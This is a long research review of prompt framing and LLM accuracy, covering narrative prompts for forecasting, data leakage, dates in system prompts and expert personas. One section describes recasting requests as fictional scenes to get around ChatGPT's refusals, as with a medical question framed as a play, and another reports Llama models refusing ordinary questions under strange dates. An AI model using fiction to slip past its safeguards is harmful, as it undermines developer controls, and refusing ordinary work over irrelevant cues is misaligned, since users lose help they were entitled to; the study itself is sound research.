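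The lecture prompt worked badly for inflation. The range of ChatGPT-4's answers included the actual rate in only four months. It included the survey figure in eight, but mostly because of extreme outliers. The Powell speech prompt worked somewhat better. ChatGPT-3.5's answers included both figures in every month, but were spread too widely to indicate either. ChatGPT-4's answers included the survey figure in every month, but in eight months only outliers reached the actual rate.

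ChatGPT-4 therefore came closer to what consumers expected than to what happened. This is roughly what we would see if it repeated beliefs from 2021 when asked about later dates, although the survey figures also come from after the cutoff. A forecaster who started from the last known figure would be much more certain about the next month than about the next year. But the middle 90% of ChatGPT-4's answers for October 2021, one month past the cutoff, ran from 2.5% to 6.25%, and its answers for most later months were no more spread out.

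The best economic result was for unemployment. When ChatGPT-4 wrote Powell's speech, its answers stayed close together, their median followed the decline in unemployment over the year, and their range included the official figure every month. ChatGPT-3.5's median for the same speech was too high in most months. In the lecture, ChatGPT-3.5 usually missed the official figure altogether, while ChatGPT-4's median was usually closer until about March 2022. The lecture and the speech differ in speaker and audience as well as in whether the prompt gives a date for the scene, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the date.

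The sentences about Ukraine made ChatGPT-4's predictions less accurate, even though they gave it true information about the period. Its median inflation figures fell below both the actual rate and the survey, and its unemployment figures also became less accurate. ChatGPT-3.5 raised its inflation figures sharply for March 2022, the month after the invasion, but many of its answers covered a range of about three percentage points.

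When Pham and Cunningham repeated the speech in May 2024, ChatGPT-4's training data ran to December 2023 and should have contained all the answers. The model gave the official unemployment figures in every trial but never the correct inflation figures. Pham and Cunningham suggest that the word "inflation" was too vague, because statisticians publish several measures of it. If so, part of the failure in 2023 may also have come from the wording of the question and had little to do with the model's ability to forecast.

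### How much came from avoiding refusals?

Pham and Cunningham suspected that stories work because they get around refusals. OpenAI's terms restrict uses such as tailored financial advice and gambling, and the researchers thought the company had made ChatGPT less likely to make predictions. In their medical example, ChatGPT-4 declined to say what might be wrong with someone who had a headache and blood in their urine. When they asked for the same consultation as a scene from a Tennessee Williams play, it listed possible causes, from a urinary infection to cancer.

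In the direct trials for Best Actor, ChatGPT-4 made no prediction 48% of the time and listed several nominees 26% of the time. It named one person in only 26 trials and chose Smith in 19 of them, so the direct prompt was right in 73% of the trials that produced a single answer. The story prompt produced a single answer in 97 trials, all of them correct. As a rough comparison, counting only single-answer trials shrinks the gap between the prompts from 78 percentage points to 27.

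The gap reverses for ChatGPT-3.5. It named one person in only 17 direct trials, but in all 17 that person was Smith, while in its stories it named him 80% of the time. The story made the model more likely to name one person, but its answers were no more accurate.

Best Actress is the clearest exception. ChatGPT-4 made no prediction in 40 of the 100 direct trials. In the other 60, it named Stewart 26 times, Colman 20 times and Chastain 13 times, so Chastain's share was about 22%. In the stories, her share was 42% and Stewart's was 24%. The most common answer therefore changed from Stewart to Chastain, which would not have happened if the story had only removed refusals. However, the refused trials might have produced a different mix of answers, so these adjusted figures are only a rough guide.

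Pham and Cunningham chose the story form to force the model to commit to a prediction, but their direct prompt did not force it to commit. A better comparison would have used a direct prompt that required exactly one name.

### Five awards at one ceremony

Asking a model one question a hundred times measures how consistently it answers, but tests only one prediction. The Academy Awards supplied only five events, all from one evening and discussed in much the same press coverage. In the stories, ChatGPT-4's most common answer was right for all four acting awards. In the direct trials, its most common answer was right for at least two of them, those won by Smith and DeBose. The stories can therefore have improved its most common answer for at most two awards.

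The scoring also rewards a model for always giving the same answer. Suppose a model gives Smith a 40% chance of winning and each of the other four nominees 15%. Smith wins in 100% of trials if the model always picks the most likely winner, but in about 40% if it picks winners in proportion to their chances. The forecast is the same in both cases, so a score of 97% or 100% doesn't mean that the model was nearly certain, or that it should have been.

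### Leakage

The models may also have known some of the results already. Forecasting researchers call it *leakage* when information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the model.

Pham and Cunningham tested whether the models had been trained on data from after September 2021 by asking about outcomes that nobody could have predicted from earlier data: the last four teams and the champion of the 2022 US college basketball tournament, the winning lottery numbers for several dates, and the highest-grossing films of January to April 2022. Both models failed every time, with direct prompts and with stories. Web search is also an unlikely explanation, because the research assistants did not use ChatGPT's search feature, and OpenAI did not offer it to subscribers until around 12 May 2023, after the Academy Awards trials had finished.

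These tests make it unlikely that the models had a full record of early 2022, but a model could have learned one famous result without learning any basketball scores. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* why a published cutoff can't rule this out. Developers publish the date to tell users when answers become unreliable, and don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may also cover only pre-training, and the human feedback that developers collect afterwards can include some newer facts.

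The repeat trials of May 2024 do not settle the question. By then ChatGPT-3.5 had a stated cutoff of January 2022, two months before the ceremony. It named Smith in every trial with either prompt. It named Chastain in 52% of direct trials and 53% of stories, after never naming her in 2023. The extra months of data may have contained better speculation about the awards, or the training data may have included some text from after the ceremony. The model still never named *CODA*, so it can't have had all the results readily available.

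ChatGPT-4 improved to 100% in many of the tests once its data covered the ceremony. Pham and Cunningham infer that its weaker answers in 2023 were real predictions. This inference assumes that a model recalls a result either every time or never. But a model that has seen a result only once or twice may recall it in some trials and not in others, which would also produce scores between those of guessing and perfect recall.

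In May 2024, more than two years after the ceremony, ChatGPT-4 named *CODA* as the Best Picture winner in 2% of direct trials and 100% of stories. Its training data ran to December 2023, so it could recall the winner without forecasting. It may have rarely done so in direct trials because the prompt asked who was "most likely" to win. An equally large gain in 2023 would therefore not have shown that the model was forecasting.

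### Stating a later cutoff

A stated date can have the same effect without a story. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. They then told it in a system prompt that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, and it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. According to Paleka and colleagues, the meeting was not announced until 8 November.

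The natural explanation is that GPT-4o had already learned the fact in training. It normally denied having information about anything from November 2023 onwards, and the later date stopped it from doing so. Paleka and colleagues warn in a footnote that they can't confirm this, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October and the model may have guessed the most likely day. Either way, the later date turned a non-answer into a correct answer without necessarily making the model better at forecasting.

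Many models underestimate how recent their training data are, so they may often have knowledge that a later date in the prompt could draw out. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff each developer publishes with the one the model states and the one tests suggest. For Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic published August 2023 and the tests found breaks in April and August 2023, but the model's stated cutoff was 2021. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 gave September 2023, ten months earlier than the test estimate of July 2024. A later date could help if such a model declines to discuss events after its stated cutoff even though its training data cover them.

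A later date can even reveal the answer by logic alone. Paleka and colleagues imagine a researcher in 2025 asking a model a question written in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The model can deduce that the answer is no if the researcher can already score the question, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, by Halawi and colleagues, had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another dataset were trivial for a similar reason.

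Future narratives can also include information from after the training cutoff. The Academy Awards prompts listed the nominees, who had not yet been announced at the cutoff, and the speech prompt included the fact that Powell would still be chairman in October 2022. The direct awards prompts listed the same nominees, so the list doesn't explain the difference between the narrative and direct prompts, but it makes both tasks easier than a forecast from September 2021 would have been.

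Search tools also leak later information when researchers let a model read the news up to a chosen date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One page dated January mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Search rankings can leak later information too. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

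### Stories against direct forecasts in 2025

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, repeated the comparison with 12 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The 464 questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and concerned events between July and December 2024. Every model received summaries of recent news about each question, and these were the same for both prompts.

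In the direct prompt, Lu called the model a superforecaster, a term for people with an excellent record of prediction, and gave it several paragraphs of advice on method. In the story prompt, Lu asked for a film script of under 150 words, set the day after the event was due. In the script, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, two well-known experts on forecasting, say whether the event happened and what probability their models had given it. The prompt includes a firm statement that their models are never wrong. Without this statement, some scripts had the two men sigh over a failed prediction.

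The measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the probability the model gave to the event in question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Unlike the share of correct names, this measure penalises overconfidence. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

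Lu took the median of five forecasts for each question. On the 334 questions of the main set, 11 of the 12 models did worse with the story than with the direct prompt. The score of OpenAI's o3, the best model with the direct prompt, worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. DeepSeek-V3's worsened from 0.180 to 0.269, which is worse than always answering 50%. GPT-4o's barely changed (0.188 to 0.194), and only the larger Qwen3 model improved, from 0.192 to 0.187.

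The remaining 130 questions provide a check on leakage through search. Lu collected their news summaries on the day each question opened, whereas for the main set she had collected them after the events and relied on their publication dates. The story again did worse, this time for 10 of the 12 models (all but the two Qwen3 models).

Lu's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a future setting alone improves predictions, but they fit the explanation that stories helped in 2023 by getting ChatGPT to answer questions it would otherwise have refused. Lu reports only nine questions that a model would not answer directly. All nine were about China and Taiwan, and only DeepSeek models declined them. With so few refusals to avoid, the story could help much less.

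However, Lu's two prompts differ in much more than the date. The direct prompt encourages the model to look up base rates (how often similar events have happened) and weigh the arguments before it answers, while the script leaves room for only a few lines. This difference may explain part of the loss in accuracy, but probably not all of it, because o3 and o3-pro also lost accuracy even though they reason at length before they write anything. The demand for forecasters who are never wrong might also have distorted the probabilities. The Claude Sonnet models became underconfident rather than overconfident, and gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

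### Smaller changes in wording

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by adding or changing only a sentence or two in each prompt. It tested 37 such prompts against a plain request for a probability, on 100 questions about events due by December 2024. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, all with stated cutoffs in July 2024 or earlier.

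The prompt closest to a future narrative was the "premortem". It instructs the model to imagine that it is one year from now and the event has definitely happened, and to explain what led to it. The model then does the same imagining that the event did not happen, and then gives its forecast. This changed the Brier score by −0.008, a slight improvement that chance could easily explain. The uncertainty range runs from an improvement of about 0.019 to a worsening of 0.003, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. Calling the model a highly accurate superforecaster changed the score by −0.001.

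None of the 37 prompts reliably improved forecasts in the main analysis, and two reliably made them worse. One of these told the model to start from a prior probability and update it (+0.030), and the other told it to propose several answers and choose among them (+0.033). A simpler analysis, which ignored differences between questions and between models, found small gains for three prompts after correction for the number of tests, but not for the premortem. Two of the three asked about the frequency of similar events, and the third asked for a general principle to guide the forecast.

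In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts, added longer ones from other research and from automatic prompt writers, and included OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. A combination that contained the premortem, base rates and lists of pros and cons changed the score by −0.009, again within the range of chance. The only reliable effect was another loss, of 0.023. It came from a prompt by experienced forecasters that asks for the odds that a statement would prove true "if you could fast-forward and find out". That prompt also has the model invent related statements and revise its odds for each, so the loss can't be attributed to the fast-forward wording.

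## Does the date in the system prompt change scores on ordinary tasks?

Most people never write a date into a prompt, but the software they use often adds one. The answer to a school mathematics problem doesn't depend on the date, but under the conditioning argument, a later date might still raise a model's score by suggesting a better-informed source. Two studies from 2026 tested this by changing only the date in the system prompt and scoring models on standard tests. In both, the date changed many individual answers, but later dates did not reliably produce better ones.

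### How the date gets into the prompt

A chat template is code that comes with a model and turns a conversation into the single text that the model continues. Templates often add a short preamble, and many insert the date from the computer's clock. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a popular library for running open models, describes a function for getting the current date and notes that system messages often require it. In Llama 3.2, the preamble gives a training cutoff of December 2023 and the current date. Someone who asks the same question on two consecutive days therefore sends two different prompts.

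Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined the templates of six open models and found that five take the date from the system clock. The sixth, Llama 3.1's, uses 26 July 2024 unless other software supplies a date. However, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, list Llama 3.1 among the models that insert the current date automatically. This disagreement doesn't affect the results, because both groups set the date themselves when testing open models.

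Companies that host models can also add a date on their own servers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked Qwen3 for the date through OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models. Qwen3's template contains no date, the system prompt was empty, and the model had no internet access, but it still gave the correct date, "July 10, 2026".

Researchers rarely control or report the date in the system prompt. Zahran and colleagues audited 11 widely used testing programs and leaderboards, and none fixes the date by default. They also read 16 conference papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. None of these papers reports the date, although 13 report the type of processor.

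### Every date of 2024

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 120 billion weights, on six datasets. They put "Current date:" followed by a date in the system prompt, testing every day of 2024. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical output, so any difference in output between dates came from the date itself. They also had one of the models check every question, and it classified none as depending on the date.

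For each model and test, they report the gap in accuracy between the best and worst dates of the year. The table summarises these gaps in percentage points.

| Test | Content | Smallest gap | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 1.38 | 2.30 | 3.51 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 2.43 | 3.80 | 6.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 0.33 | 1.46 | 2.53 |
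| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.03 | 7.75 | 14.42 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 1.83 | 4.81 | 7.32 |

The first three tests are multiple choice, and their gaps average 2.52 points. The sixth dataset, on translation from English, also showed differences.

The gaps are larger in mathematics and programming, probably because the answers are longer. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers measured the model's probability for a single token. A worked solution has many tokens, and one different word near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning. When they asked the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model to reason step by step on MMLU, its accuracy varied more with the date than when it answered immediately. Adding five worked examples to the prompt reduced the average multiple-choice gap only slightly, from 2.52 points to 2.27.

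The date mostly affects questions the model is unsure about. On MMLU, the same Llama model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% on questions where that answer stayed the same all year, and 42% on questions where it changed with the date.

No date gave consistently better scores. For each of the 27 combinations of a model and a multiple-choice test, the researchers calculated the correlation between the date and accuracy. The median was 0.02, where 0 means no trend and 1 means that accuracy rose steadily through the year. They also checked whether dates that raised a model's accuracy on one test raised it on another, and whether dates that helped one model helped others. In both comparisons, a date moved the two scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

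The individual correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. If the 366 results were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond about 0.1 in either direction. So accuracy probably rose over the year in some combinations and fell in others.

The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the three multiple-choice sets from 3 to 9 December 2025. They left the system prompt empty because OpenAI adds the date on its servers. Accuracy varied by up to 4% over the week, with the largest variation on GPQA. Two runs on each date always gave the same score, so random variation within a day is an unlikely cause. But the researchers couldn't set the date, so they couldn't separate its effect from the effect of any changes OpenAI made to its servers that week.

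### Why the gap between the worst and best date is misleading

The gap between the worst and best of 366 dates is much larger than the difference between two ordinary dates. Suppose that each date shifts a model's accuracy by an independent random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average,

highest − lowest of 366 draws ≈ 5.9σ

difference between two random draws = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.1σ.

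The gap between the extremes would therefore be about five times the typical difference, even though no date is special.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide enough detail to check this for the smaller Llama 3.1 model on MMLU. Its accuracy was about 67%, and the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of that average, or about 0.5 points, so two random dates would differ by about 0.6 points. The reported gap is 2.11 points, or about four standard deviations. This is smaller than the formula predicts, perhaps because similar dates have similar effects, so the 366 dates are not independent draws.

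Small test sets also widen the gaps, because each question counts for more. GSM8K contains 1,319 problems, but eight of the nine reported gaps are multiples of 1/132, which suggests the researchers used only about a tenth of the problems. Similarly, seven of the nine MMLU gaps are multiples of 1/285, although the full set has 14,042 questions. The researchers don't mention using subsets, so this is only an inference from the published figures.

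The standard deviation doesn't automatically grow with the number of settings tried, so it can also be used to compare the date with other sources of variation. For the same Llama model on MMLU, the standard deviation was 0.78% of the average for the date, 0.61% for the number of questions processed at once (the batch size), 0.52% for numerical precision and 0.75% for the order of the answer options. Six wordings of the system prompt, some of which called the model an expert, also gave 0.78%. The researchers conclude that the date matters more than batch size or precision, but the evidence is weak because they tried only eight batch sizes and three levels of precision on one model.

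Without a date in the system prompt, every model's accuracy still fell within the range of its scores across the year.

### Answers that change while the score does not

A model can get the same score with two different dates but answer different questions correctly. Zahran and colleagues therefore measured *churn*, the share of test questions that switch between right and wrong when only the date changes. If changing the date on a 100-question test turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, churn is 10% and accuracy stays the same.

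They tested six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 24 billion weights on GSM8K, HumanEval, four subjects from MMLU, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as "use no commas". Each test had 96 questions. They compared nine dates between 2024 and 2026, which they call plausible because someone could have run the test on any of them. The models always chose the most likely next token, so repeated runs with the same date and settings gave identical answers.

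Across the 24 combinations of model and test, the median churn between two plausible dates was 6.6%, and the highest was 23.7%. The median change in accuracy was only 2.3 points. The table shows each model's average churn over the four tests and two comparisons.

| Model | Two plausible dates | Two consecutive days | Different batch size, same date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
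| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

Moving the date by one day flips a median of 4.3% of answers. Changing the batch size, which affects tiny rounding errors in the calculations but leaves the prompt unchanged, flips a median of 4.2%. For most of these models, the date therefore seems to act like any other small disturbance. The Llama models are a partial exception, because switching between two plausible dates flips about twice as many of their answers as switching between two consecutive days.

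The change in accuracy is also about what random flips would produce. With 96 questions and 6.6% churn, about six answers flip. If each flip is equally likely to gain or lose a correct answer, the score changes by about two questions on average, or 2.1 points, which is close to the observed 2.3. With 1,000 questions and the same churn, the average change would be only about 0.6 points.

In one example, changing the date changed the answer to a question that had nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 counts as 0. When the date was 10 February 2025, the model calculated 1² + 1 = 2, failed to reduce it to 0, and gave the wrong answer that there were no zeros. When the date was 12 February 2025, it reduced the 2 to 0 and gave the correct answer, x = 1.

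The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to compare IFEval answers that a model had written under different plausible dates. GPT-5.4 never chose a winner when the two answers were identical, and it preferred one in 61% to 73% of the comparisons where they differed. These preferences don't show that dates affect quality in any particular way, because a judge may prefer one of two different answers whatever caused the difference.

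### Searching for harmful dates

Zahran and colleagues also looked for the dates that most changed a model's next-token probabilities on 32 ordinary prompts. They searched among about 3.7 million strings with years from 0000 to 9999, including impossible dates such as 31 February. They then chose dates in two ways. One was to take the date with the largest change in output, without looking at accuracy. The other was to score dates from the search on 32 separate questions and take the one that lowered accuracy most. They tested the chosen dates on the 96 questions that neither method had used.

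After correction for the number of tests, only the two Llama models lost more accuracy than chance could easily explain. The table shows all five cases.

| Model and test | Stated date | Accuracy at the normal date | Accuracy at the stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 69.8% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 1 July 1963 | 67.7% | 49.0% |
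| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 87.5% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 70.8% | 34.4% |

The largest loss, 36.5 points, came mostly from refusals. With the date set to 3846, the larger Llama model missed 36 questions it had previously answered correctly. An automatic search for phrases such as "I cannot" and "knowledge cutoff" flagged 33 of the 36 responses. One response included the objection that "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846".

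For the smaller model, the researchers read all 41 answers that went from right to wrong on MMLU and IFEval under the dates chosen without looking at accuracy. Of these, 61% were refusals and 24% were ordinary wrong answers. In the remaining 15%, the model answered but first added a comment that broke a formatting rule. For example, when a prompt forbade commas, the model used them in a sentence questioning whether 1 July 1963 was a valid date. Most of the refusals were generic, like "I can't help with that", and only 6 of the 25 mentioned the date, year or cutoff.

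The model still had much of the knowledge it needed. The drop in score with the 1941 date shrank from 18.8 to 5.2 points when the researchers asked for a direct answer and compared the probabilities of the answer letters, which made refusal impossible.

The stated cutoff also matters. Llama 3.2's preamble gives its knowledge cutoff as December 2023, which is impossible if the current date is in 1941. When the researchers changed the cutoff to 1900, the MMLU loss disappeared and the IFEval loss fell from 20.8 to 5.2 points. Changing it to 3000 also reduced the losses, to 7.3 points on MMLU and 12.5 on IFEval. That cutoff is still after the current date, so the contradiction can't be the whole explanation.

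For the larger Llama model, the exact day matters more than the year. When the date was 14 July 3846, the model scored one point higher on MMLU than with its normal date, but when it was 17 January 3846, the model scored 36.5 points lower. A refusal may therefore depend on the exact digits and words in the date as well as on how strange the date is.

No plausible date caused a statistically significant loss compared with a model's normal date. Some differences were still large, such as gpt-oss's IFEval scores of 49.0% under one plausible date and 72.9% under another. This model often repeats itself until it runs out of space without giving a final answer, and some dates make that more common.

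### Did GPT-4 write less in winter?

In December 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. One popular explanation was that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. According to CIO Dive, Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, ran the best-known test of this idea.

In a post that Willison quotes on his website, Lynch reports giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task many times, with a system prompt that said it was either May or December. The average length of 477 responses was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% less, though the post doesn't give the unit. A t-test gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, so a difference this large would be extremely unlikely by chance alone.

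Science Times (2023) reports that AI researcher Ian Arawjo considered the test fundamentally flawed and couldn't reproduce the result with a sample of 240. That sample was probably large enough to detect a real effect. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630, so if the effect was real, Arawjo had about a 4% chance of missing it at the usual 5% significance level with 240 responses for each month, or about a 26% chance with 240 in total. Semafor described the winter hypothesis as "not proven" at the time, and OpenAI said that any laziness was unintentional.

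Even a reliable difference between Lynch's two prompts wouldn't show that winter was the cause. Zahran and colleagues found that switching between two plausible dates changed the length of an answer by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. These are changes in individual answers, so averages over hundreds of answers should vary less. Still, a test of the winter hypothesis would need several dates in each season and more than one task. It would also need to measure quality, since a shorter program may be just as good.

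The later studies give the hypothesis little support, though they didn't test GPT-4 Turbo. If models in general had learned to work less in December, their scores should all fall around then, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no such shared drop in their multiple-choice tests. Llama 3.2 3B is a possible exception. Zahran and colleagues found that January dates changed its output about five times as much as a typical date did. The mid-December and mid-January dates that changed it most also tended to lower its MMLU and IFEval scores slightly, though none of these drops was statistically significant. They compared every date with one in July, so January may stand out only because it is half a year away.

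### Is a later date better?

Neither study found any general benefit from later dates, but most of the dates they tested are close together. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues covered only 2024. Even if a model inferred the quality of a source from its date, it would probably infer about the same quality for mathematics written in February 2024 as in November. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of dating a prompt 2050.

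Zahran and colleagues tested more distant years with the larger Llama model. They kept the day at 14 July and tried about 50 years between 0001 and 9999, including 2030, 2100 and every later century up to 3000. The model's GSM8K and MMLU scores never rose or fell by more than 5.2 points. With 96 questions, a change of a few points is hard to distinguish from chance, so a future date could still have a small benefit.

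Their search gives some evidence about the other four models. They chose the dates that changed the output most, without regard to accuracy. With those dates, accuracy fell in 5 of the 16 combinations of model and test, rose in 10 and stayed the same in one. But 8 of the 10 gains came with past dates. Granite, for example, improved by 6.2 points on IFEval with a date in December 1300. The largest gain, 8.3 points for SmolLM3 on HumanEval, came with a future date, in the year 3304. SmolLM3 solved 17 problems it had previously failed and failed 9 it had previously solved, a difference chance could easily explain (p = 0.17). None of the gains was statistically significant.

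These tests also differ from the proposal by Hubinger and colleagues, which was to put the future date on a document. The date in a system prompt indicates when a user is talking to the assistant, and a model can repeat that date without treating it as the present. School mathematics and short programs don't require knowledge from the future. A future date might have more effect on a research problem, which neither study included.

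Users have little to gain on ordinary tasks from searching for a date that raises scores. The best score from trying every date in a year would probably be well above the average, but mostly by luck. A date that raised a model's score on one multiple-choice test was about as likely to lower its score on another as to raise it. Anyone comparing models should use the same date for all of them and report it, or remove the date from the template.

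## Does telling a model that it is an expert make it more accurate?

An *expert persona* is a prompt that tells the model it is an expert, which suggests a better author more directly than a date does. AI companies recommend such prompts. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton business school, found the advice to "assign a role" in a Google guide, "You are an expert AI tax analyst" in Anthropic's documentation and "You are a world-class Python developer" in OpenAI's. According to *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), the intuition is that a persona gives the task a context and so activates a more relevant part of the model's knowledge. This is close to the conditioning argument.

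For questions with known answers, early studies supported telling a model that it is an expert. Larger tests since then have mostly found little or no gain in accuracy from expert personas, while ignorant personas have often lowered it.

### The gains of 2023

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, tested GPT-3.5 on 12 sets of reasoning problems. For mathematics, the prompt told the model that it was an excellent teacher who always teaches math problems correctly. The researchers sampled several replies in which the model accepted the role, chose the one that best captured it, and placed the prompt and that reply before every question. They mainly compared this with asking the question alone.

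The persona raised the score on 10 of the 12 sets. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. On a task where the model joins the last letters of several words, it rose from 23.8% to 84.2%.

Much of this improvement probably came from writing out intermediate steps. GPT-3.5 already wrote out steps without a persona on nine of the sets, where the average gain was 3.2 percentage points. On the other three, the gains were 29, 34 and 60 points. In one of those three, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips, and the prompt told it that it was the coin, not an expert. On two of the three, the phrase "Let's think step by step", which mentions no role, worked better than the persona. Kong and colleagues describe role-play as an implicit trigger for step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step phrase barely changed the AQuA score, though, so the persona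 must have had some other effect there, perhaps by prompting better steps.

They also compared eight roles on AQuA and on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems.

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Math teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
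| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Math rookie | 45.3% | 72.9% |

AQuA's test set has 254 problems, so the model answered one more correctly as a mathematician than as a farmer. The farmer role raised the score by 6.3 points, compared with 10.3 for the teacher role, so most of the gain doesn't depend on a claim to know mathematics. Small details of the prompt also mattered. Ending the model's acceptance of the role with a cheerful sentence about exploring the wonders of mathematics together raised the AQuA score from 61.4% to 63.8%.

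In the other early study, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) gave MMLU exam questions to Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, and asked which answer it would choose "if you were" a particular person. The model scored higher on average when answering as an expert in the exact subject than as an expert in a related subject, and higher as a related expert than as an unrelated one. This order held in all four broad fields of the test.

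Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas* that the study had no condition without a persona. Its neutral personas were "student", "average student", "person" and "average person". A model told it is a computer science expert could outscore one told it is an average student because the expert label helps, because the student label hurts, or both. Only a prompt with no persona could separate these explanations.

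### A test of 162 roles

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, included that comparison. They asked 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects, first with no role and then with each of 162 roles. Of these, 112 were occupations, such as lawyer or software engineer, and 50 were relationships, such as mother or friend. The prompts told the model either that it was this person or that it was talking to this person, each in two wordings. The nine open instruction-tuned models had 3 to 72 billion weights. (They include Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so the results are newer than the paper's first version.)

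None of the 162 roles made the models significantly more accurate than using no role. Most made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy. No role detectably changed the accuracy of the 7B or 72B version of Qwen2.5, while more roles lowered accuracy in the 70B version of Llama 3 than in the smaller version.

Matching the role to the subject helped slightly. The model did better on law questions with a lawyer role than with a doctor role, for example, but on average a matching role raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over a non-matching one, or about ten questions in 2,410. Telling the model that it was talking to a person in the role also worked slightly better than telling it that it was that person. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a persona works by suggesting an expert author.

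A role that makes no difference on average could still help with particular questions. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculated a score for the best role on each question, chosen after seeing the results. This score was well above the score without a role, but that says little about what personas can do. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options and makes a new guess for each role. The probability that at least one of the 162 guesses is right is

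1 − 0.75¹⁶² ≈ 1,

so picking the best role afterwards would give a model with no knowledge a nearly perfect score.

An expert role is only useful if someone can pick it in advance. The researchers tried several methods of doing this on the largest model of each family. One chose the role worded most like the question. Another used a small trained model to identify the question's subject, with 78.1% accuracy, and then chose the matching role that had worked best on other questions. A third used a model trained to predict which roles would lead to the right answer. Most of these methods were barely better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen2.5 they were worse.

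Personas do change what models answer. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases for every model and dataset. A persona, like the date in a system prompt, can therefore change many answers without making them more accurate overall.

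### The Wharton study

Basil and colleagues used harder questions and asked each one many times. Their first test was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% of these right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with unrestricted web access. The second test was 300 MMLU-Pro questions in engineering, law and chemistry, with ten options each.

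The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the twelve prompts, one had no persona, eight described the model as a "world-class expert" in a named field, and three gave it a persona with little knowledge. The low-knowledge personas were a layperson with no special training, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who "thinks the moon is made of cheese".

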